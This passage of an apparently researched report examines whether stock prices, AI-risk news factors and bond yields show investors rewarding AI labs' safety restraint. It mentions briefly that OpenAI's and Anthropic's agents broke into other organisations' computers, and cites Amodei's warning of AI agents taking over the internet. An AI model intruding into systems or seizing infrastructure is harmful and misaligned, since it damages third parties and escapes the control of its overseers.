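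The first-day share price doesn't clearly show how investors viewed the promise Amodei made that day. The shares fell by about 13% between the first trade and the close, which is consistent with investors believing the promise and disliking costly restraint. But the whole market also fell, and according to The Paypers, Reuters attributed the shares' decline to investors taking early profits. The promise also repeated much of what Amodei had said in September, so investors may have learned little from it.

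The first day's price reflected trading in only a small part of the company, because the offering covered about 7.5% of outstanding shares and most existing holders could not yet sell theirs. When few shares are available, the most enthusiastic buyers have more influence on the price, and sceptics find it harder to borrow shares to bet against the company. PitchBook expects 2027 to be the weakest year in its forecast, as Anthropic releases the remaining shares for sale in stages around its first earnings reports.

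## What research on market prices shows

Anthropic's first day of trading gave one price for one company on a day when the whole market fell. Researchers can learn more by averaging over many companies and dates, because random price movements tend to cancel out. Economists have done this with news about AI risks, releases of new models, and interest rates. Their results bear only indirectly on restraint, which they did not set out to measure.

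### News about AI risk

Economists call a risk "priced" if investors demand a higher average return for holding shares exposed to it. They expect this higher return only for risks that investors can't escape by owning many companies. If one firm's chatbot leaks customer data, a fund with thousands of holdings loses little, but owning many companies offers less protection against a new law that affects every firm.

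Shen (2026), in *Are AI Risks Priced in the U.S. Stock Market?*, tested whether any kind of AI risk meets this definition. The method has six steps:

1. Shen searched *Wall Street Journal* articles from 2016 to 2025 for those containing both an AI term and a word for risk or uncertainty. This left 7,787 articles, about 2% of the total.
2. A statistical model grouped words that tend to appear together into 18 topics. Shen read 20 leading articles on each topic and kept the 14 topics where at least five articles discussed real or possible harm from AI.
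3. Shen compared the words in each topic with the definitions in the MIT AI Risk Repository, a catalogue of 1,725 risks in seven domains. Only four domains matched: privacy and security, misinformation, malicious use, and socioeconomic and environmental harm.
4. For each of these domains, Shen measured the amount of coverage each day and subtracted what the previous day's coverage would have predicted. The unexpected part is the risk factor.
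5. Shen estimated each stock's β to each factor, meaning how strongly the stock moved on the trading day after a surprise in the news. The main version used three months of daily returns.
6. Shen checked whether stocks with higher βs earned more in the following month.

In one of the last step's two tests, Shen imagined buying the fifth of stocks with the highest β and selling the fifth with the lowest. For the misinformation factor, this would have earned 0.49% to 0.57% a month (roughly 6% to 7% a year) after allowing for the market and other standard influences on returns. The other three factors produced no reliable gain.

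The other test, named after the economists Eugene Fama and James MacBeth, uses every stock. Each month, Shen compared about 3,700 stocks and estimated how much extra return went with each unit of exposure to each factor, holding the other exposures constant, then checked whether the average of the monthly estimates was too far from zero to be chance. The average for misinformation was in all 30 versions of the test, while none of the 90 estimates for the other factors were. The result also held for the years before ChatGPT.

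This pattern is consistent, but there are good reasons to be cautious about it. The unadjusted difference in returns between high- and low-β stocks was 0.43% a month and not statistically significant. Shen also tried 75 combinations of methods for the misinformation portfolio, and only 24 gave a significant result, most of them at the lenient 10% level. Exposure to the factor also hardly lasted, as the gap in β between the top and bottom groups fell from 0.0915 when Shen formed them to 0.0044, about 5% as large, in the month when they earned their returns.

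#### Why the premium is not a reward for commitments

The misinformation factor comes from a single topic that covers elections, government policy, AI regulation and online platforms, so most of it is not about misinformation. Its peaks coincide with the EU AI Act, American executive orders and state laws, the Bletchley Park summit declaration, and technology companies' voluntary safety commitments. Shen therefore interprets a rise in the factor as good news about the clarity of AI policy.

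Shen sorted companies by how their shares responded to news, not by what they had promised, so the study doesn't show that investors reward safety commitments. A developer with an elaborate safety policy could have a lower β than a fast-growing retailer that had never made a promise about AI. The only trait Shen reliably found among high-β companies was faster asset growth.

A premium also usually means a lower share price. Suppose investors expect a share to be worth $110 in a year. They will pay $100 for it today if they require a 10% return, but about $95 if they require 16%. Shen interprets the premium as extra return that investors demanded because these stocks do badly when AI policy is uncertain. The higher required return makes it more expensive for such companies to raise money.

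A better test would compare the share prices of companies that made a commitment with those of similar companies that didn't, on the days around the announcement. Even that is difficult, because the leading developers made many of their voluntary commitments together, at the White House in July 2023, leaving few similar companies to compare them with.

#### The missing factor for system failures

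Shen could not build a factor for "AI system safety, failures, and limitations", the repository domain closest to the subject of most safety commitments, because none of the 14 topics matched it. The *Journal* published such stories, including one about fears of human extinction and another about Microsoft limiting its Bing chatbot after unhinged replies, but they did not form a distinct topic. The articles also stop in December 2025, before OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents broke into other organisations' computers.

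So the study can't show whether investors demand a premium for the risk of losing control of AI. Shen expected system failures to matter less because many of them affect only one company. But a risk can lower a share price without carrying a premium. As in the earlier example, a 10% chance of ruin should lower the price a fund will pay for a lab's shares by about 10%, even if the fund is widely diversified. Tests like Shen's measure only the premium, so they wouldn't detect that loss.

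### What investors reward when a new model comes out

An event study of safety pauses would be more direct. But assuming the earlier figure of 3.5% for price noise over three days, a researcher would need about 50 separate pauses to detect an average fall of 1%. For comparison, the study would also need similar accidents that were not followed by a pause. The handful of pauses in 2026 is far too few, though model releases are much more common.

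In *The Cross-Section of Stock Returns and AI Exposure*, Borri, Liu and Tsyvinski (2026) studied releases using data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to more than 400 AI models. They tracked weekly growth in text processed, money spent and active users from January 2024 to April 2026. They sorted companies by how closely their share prices followed this growth.

Over the five days around a release from a leading lab, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by 1.7%. After adjusting for market movements and other standard factors, the difference was 0.9%, significant only at the 10% level. Share prices responded less to releases of weaker models. The gap in returns fits an earlier result by Eisfeldt, Schubert and Zhang, which Borri and colleagues cite. After ChatGPT came out, companies whose workers' tasks were most exposed to AI gained about 5% relative to the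 least exposed. That estimate is larger but comes from one event.

Investors evidently pay for better AI, or for the profits they think it will bring. But these gains don't necessarily go to the developers. Borri and colleagues found the highest exposure in retail, and OpenAI and Anthropic had no listed shares during the period. The results come from a short boom. Even in weeks without a release, the most exposed companies beat the least exposed by about 0.34%, and across all weeks the gap was 0.6% a week, or more than 30% a year. Investors are unlikely to have demanded such a large premium for bearing risk, and it is more likely that good news about AI kept surprising them.

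A delay for safety usually postpones the gain from a release without cancelling it, so investors wouldn't necessarily punish a delay by as much as they reward a release. If a release adds 1.7% to the value of a group of companies, and investors require a return of 10% a year, a three-month delay loses about 2.4% of that gain. This is 0.04% of the companies' value, which is too small for any event study to detect.

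The loss could be much larger if the delay lets a rival win the developer's customers. But the companies that use AI might then lose nothing, since they could buy the rival's model. Investors may also learn from a pause that a model is more dangerous than they thought, or that its developer is more careful. We can use releases to estimate roughly how much investors value progress, which puts an upper limit on what some delays can cost, but we can't use them to learn what investors think of the decision to wait.

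### The argument from interest rates

Share prices reflect both expectations about AI and expectations about who will profit from it. In *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing*, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish (2023) propose using long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates instead. They argue that these rates should rise if investors expect AI either to make the world very rich or to kill everyone.

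The argument depends on consumption smoothing, people's preference for fairly steady spending over time. Suppose a household can spend $100,000 this year and expects to spend $130,000 next year. An extra dollar will matter less to it next year, when it is richer. Under a common assumption about preferences, that later dollar is worth only 77 cents to it today (100 ÷ 130), so it will lend money only at about 30% interest. If everyone expects to get richer this quickly, everyone wants to borrow and nobody wants to save, so interest rates rise until borrowing and saving balance.

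Expecting extinction also raises interest rates. If there is a 10% chance that nobody will be alive next year, a promise of $1 next year is worth at most 90 cents now. Lenders then need about 11% interest to break even (1 ÷ 0.9 ≈ 1.11).

In its simplest form, the relationship is:

real interest rate = impatience + growth ÷ willingness to shift spending between years

Chow and colleagues set impatience, which includes the chance of dying, at 1% and the willingness to shift spending over time at 1. Growth of 1% a year then gives a real interest rate of 2%. If AI raised growth to 30%, the rate would be 31%, which would be unprecedented.

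A test using forecasts for 89 countries found that real interest rates were, on average, about half a percentage point higher for each additional percentage point of growth that forecasters expected over the next ten years. Even at that rate, expected growth of 30% would add about 15 points to rates. But changes in expected growth explained at most 10% of the changes in interest rates, so other influences could easily hide a modest effect from AI.

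In the online post that preceded the paper, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish noted that real interest rates over 30 to 50 years were low. They reasoned that investors were either right to think transformative AI was decades away or badly wrong. In March 2026 Halperin was still discussing why Silicon Valley's growth expectations weren't reflected in interest rates, according to the Mercatus Center's *Basil Halperin on Macroeconomic Policy in an Age of Transformative AI* (2026).

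Low interest rates are good evidence that investors did not expect 30% growth soon, but weak evidence that they dismissed a 10% chance of extinction. A 10% chance within 30 years, spread evenly, is about 0.35% a year and would raise the yield on a 30-year bond by about 0.35 percentage points. A 25% chance would add roughly one point. Yields move that much for many other reasons. Christensen and Rudebusch (2026) note that Federal Reserve policymakers have debated AI's effect on interest rates, but they also cite a governor's argument that tariffs were pushing rates down.

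#### Objections to the theory

The most serious objection is that the gains from AI may not be shared evenly. Marginal Revolution's *AGI Could Lower Interest Rates* (2026) reproduces the abstract of a paper by the economist Caleb Maresca, who models an economy where AI automates most human labour. In his main scenario, growth rises from 2% to 11%, yet the interest rate on safe assets falls to nearly zero. This can happen, for example, if the gains go mainly to shareholders, while people who rely on safe bonds expect to be poorer and save more. Many actual households may expect to lose their jobs, unlike the average household in the earlier example, which expects a raise.

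Uncertainty can have a similar effect. People who think AI might make them either rich or destitute may save more in case they end up destitute. Their extra saving pushes interest rates down, even if they expect faster growth on average.

Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects to treating economic growth as a single number, because growth "is not really one thing". Chow and colleagues themselves describe a case where the kind of growth matters. If AI keeps producing new things people badly want, such as cures for ageing, an extra dollar may be as valuable in a rich future as it is now. Interest rates then wouldn't rise with growth, though they would still rise with the risk of extinction.

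People may also not behave as the theory assumes. Someone who fears the end of the world may keep saving because the savings will be useful if that fear turns out to be wrong. Chow and colleagues cite studies in Malawi in which people who expected to live longer saved or invested more, so individuals seem to respond to their own chances of dying. The evidence is weaker for dangers to a whole population, and the studies they cite on saving and fear of nuclear war during the Cold War give mixed results.

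#### What bond yields do around model releases

If better AI makes either extreme more likely, long-term bond yields should rise when a lab releases an impressive model. Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found in *Pricing Transformative AI* that they fell. A July 2026 revision, *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, covers more releases and a longer window. Björkegren (2026), in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI*, extended the 2025 study to open-weight models, which anyone can download and modify.

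| Releases | Window around each release | Change in long-term US yields |
|---|---|---|
| 15 events, 2023–24 | 15 trading days either side | Down more than 0.12 points |
| 30 dates, November 2022 to December 2025 | 30 days before to 30 trading days after | Down more than 0.10 points at some maturities |
| 24 closed models, 2022–25 | 15 trading days either side | Down about 0.10 points |
| 23 open models, 2022–25 | 15 trading days either side | Up about 0.10 points |
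| All 47 models | 15 trading days either side | About zero |

Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly around releases that led forecasters to expect general AI sooner. In their simplest model, the average release lowered either expected growth in consumption by about 0.05 percentage points a year or the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by about 0.1 percentage points. An extreme outcome means extinction or such abundance that money no longer matters.

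The fall in yields around new model releases could mean that investors became less worried about extinction or less hopeful about growth. They might also have expected AI's profits to go to wealthy people who save more, or to improve the government's finances and make its bonds safer. Andrews and Farboodi say they can't tell from their data which explanation is right.

The size of the effect is also suspicious. According to Björkegren, the original estimates imply that the releases of 2023 and 2024 together lowered long-term yields by 1.5 percentage points, when those yields averaged about 4.25%. His own finding that open and closed models have opposite effects is hard to explain by the technology, which is similar in both. It could reflect beliefs about who will profit, or release dates that coincided with other news. With so few releases, chance is a real possibility. These studies give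 some evidence that investors expect AI to affect the wider economy, but almost none about whether they want it to be safer.

### Why share prices can miss extinction

Investors who take seriously the risk that AI will end humanity have little financial reason to push down a lab's share price. An investor who thinks a lab is about to kill everyone could sell its shares short, which means borrowing shares, selling them and hoping to buy them back for less. But if the investor is right, nobody will be left to enjoy the profit. The investor benefits only if other investors become frightened first and the price falls while there is still time to spend the money.

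Extinction would make every investment worthless at once, so comparing asset prices may not reveal how likely investors think it is. Andrews and Farboodi show that if two assets pay out on the same date, the ratio of their prices depends only on what investors expect if humanity survives. The chance of extinction reduces both prices by the same proportion, so it cancels out of the ratio.

The next table compares extinction with a disaster that people survive. In this invented example, each has a 2% chance. The survivable disaster would destroy 90% of an AI lab's value and half the value of the stock market, but governments would still repay their bonds. All the assets pay out on the same date, and a dollar is equally valuable in every future where people are alive.

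| | Survivable disaster | Extinction |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on the lab's share price | −1.8% | −2% |
| Effect on the whole stock market | −1.0% | −2% |
| Effect on government bonds | None | −2% |
| Lab's abnormal return, if β is 1 | −0.8% | 0 |

The abnormal return does not reflect the worse disaster, because an event study compares the lab with a market that has fallen just as far. It also misses the market-wide benefit of restraint. If a pause cut the chance of extinction from 2% to 1%, the value of every asset in the example would rise by about 1%, including the shares of the lab's competitors. If the pause also cost the lab 3% of its value, its shares would fall by 2% while the market rose by 1%. A researcher would record an abnormal return of −3% and might conclude that investors disapproved of the pause, even if all of them welcomed it.

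Extinction risk would lower some asset prices more than others, because assets pay out at different times. With a 1% chance of extinction each year, a payment due next year loses 1% of its value and one due in 30 years loses 26%. Shares in companies whose profits lie far in the future, including many AI companies, would fall the most. But these shares also fall the most when interest rates rise for any other reason, so the pattern wouldn't be enough to identify the cause.

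Hopes for AI can also hide these fears in market prices. Andrews and Farboodi show in the first version of their paper that extinction and limitless abundance have identical effects on prices, since money is useless in both. In less extreme cases, Chow and colleagues point out that faster growth has an unclear effect on share prices because it raises both future profits and the interest rate that investors use to value them. A simple formula for a share price is next year's payout divided by the difference between the required return and the growth rate. A share that will pay $5 next year, with a required return of 7% and growth of 2%, is worth $100. If AI raises growth to 4% and the required return to 10%, the price falls to about $83, even though the company is growing faster.

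They also thought share prices were a poor guide because OpenAI had capped its investors' profits and leading labs were private. Both objections have weakened since 2023, because OpenAI has abolished its cap and Anthropic now has a daily share price.

#### Disasters that investors can price

Share prices can reflect the risk of a disaster if some investors expect to survive it with different amounts of money. Chow and colleagues cite a study of the Cuban Missile Crisis of October 1962 by Finer, who compared American companies by how exposed their headquarters were to the Soviet missiles in Cuba. Shares in the more exposed companies fell further. A nuclear strike on one city would have ruined some companies and spared others, so investors had a reason to prefer the ones out of range. The same paper cites Burdekin and Siklos, who studied share prices in the United States, Canada and Mexico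 and concluded that investors saw very little risk of nuclear war.

A takeover of the internet by AI agents, which Amodei warned could cause hundreds of billions of dollars in damage, would be a disaster of this kind. The lab responsible might go bankrupt and insurers might face enormous claims, while a company that used few computers could keep operating. If investors believed a lab's testing made a takeover less likely, they would have a selfish reason to pay more for its shares. Investors are therefore more likely to reward restraint when the danger is lawsuits, outages and regulation than when it is extinction.

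Investors who fear a survivable disaster buy government bonds as safe assets that will still pay out in hard times, which pushes yields down. Fear of extinction pushes yields up, so investors worried about both could leave bond yields almost unchanged.

### When investors shun a company

Some investors refuse to own companies they disapprove of, whatever the return. Shen summarises the best-known evidence, a 2009 study by Hong and Kacperczyk of "sin stocks", which are shares in alcohol, tobacco and gambling companies. Institutions constrained by social norms held fewer of these shares, and sin stocks earned higher returns than other stocks.

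The higher returns come from a lower share price. If many investors refuse to buy a company's shares, the remaining investors have to own more of them than they would like. They accept the extra risk only if the shares are cheap. The company then gets less money for each new share it sells, so its cost of capital rises.

Distaste may not explain the whole premium. Hong and Kacperczyk also attributed it to a greater risk of lawsuits, which social disapproval increases. The same ambiguity would affect any study of AI companies, because a lab that investors considered reckless would probably also face more lawsuits.

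Whatever its share of the premium, distaste has a large effect only if a great many investors feel it. Suppose investors would require an extra 0.25% a year for bearing a company's own risks if all of them were willing to hold it. If half of them refuse, the rest must hold twice as much and will require about twice the premium. The general formula is:

extra return = 0.25% × share who refuse ÷ share who are willing

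The table uses the same pricing formula as before, starting from a company whose required return is 5 percentage points higher than its growth.

| Share of investors' money that avoids the company | Extra return the others require | Fall in share price |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.03 points a year | 0.6% |
| 50% | 0.25 points a year | 4.8% |
| 80% | 1 point a year | 17% |
| 90% | 2.25 points a year | 31% |

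A boycott by a tenth of investors hardly affects the company, because the other investors need only a tiny discount to buy the shares the boycotters sell. That discount also gives the buyers a slightly better return. Investors who want a lab to be more careful may achieve more by keeping their shares and voting, at least where the founders don't control the vote.

The same mechanism could work against careful companies. If enough investors refused to own a lab's shares because they disliked its repeated product delays, they could raise its cost of capital. But delays that reduce profits would also lower the share price, and a researcher would have trouble separating the two effects.

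Investors show little sign of a boycott in either direction. In the survey of 800 institutions mentioned earlier, 96% said they were actively investing in AI. Even if the other 4% all refused on principle and held 4% of the money, the formula would give an extra return of only about 0.01 percentage points a year.
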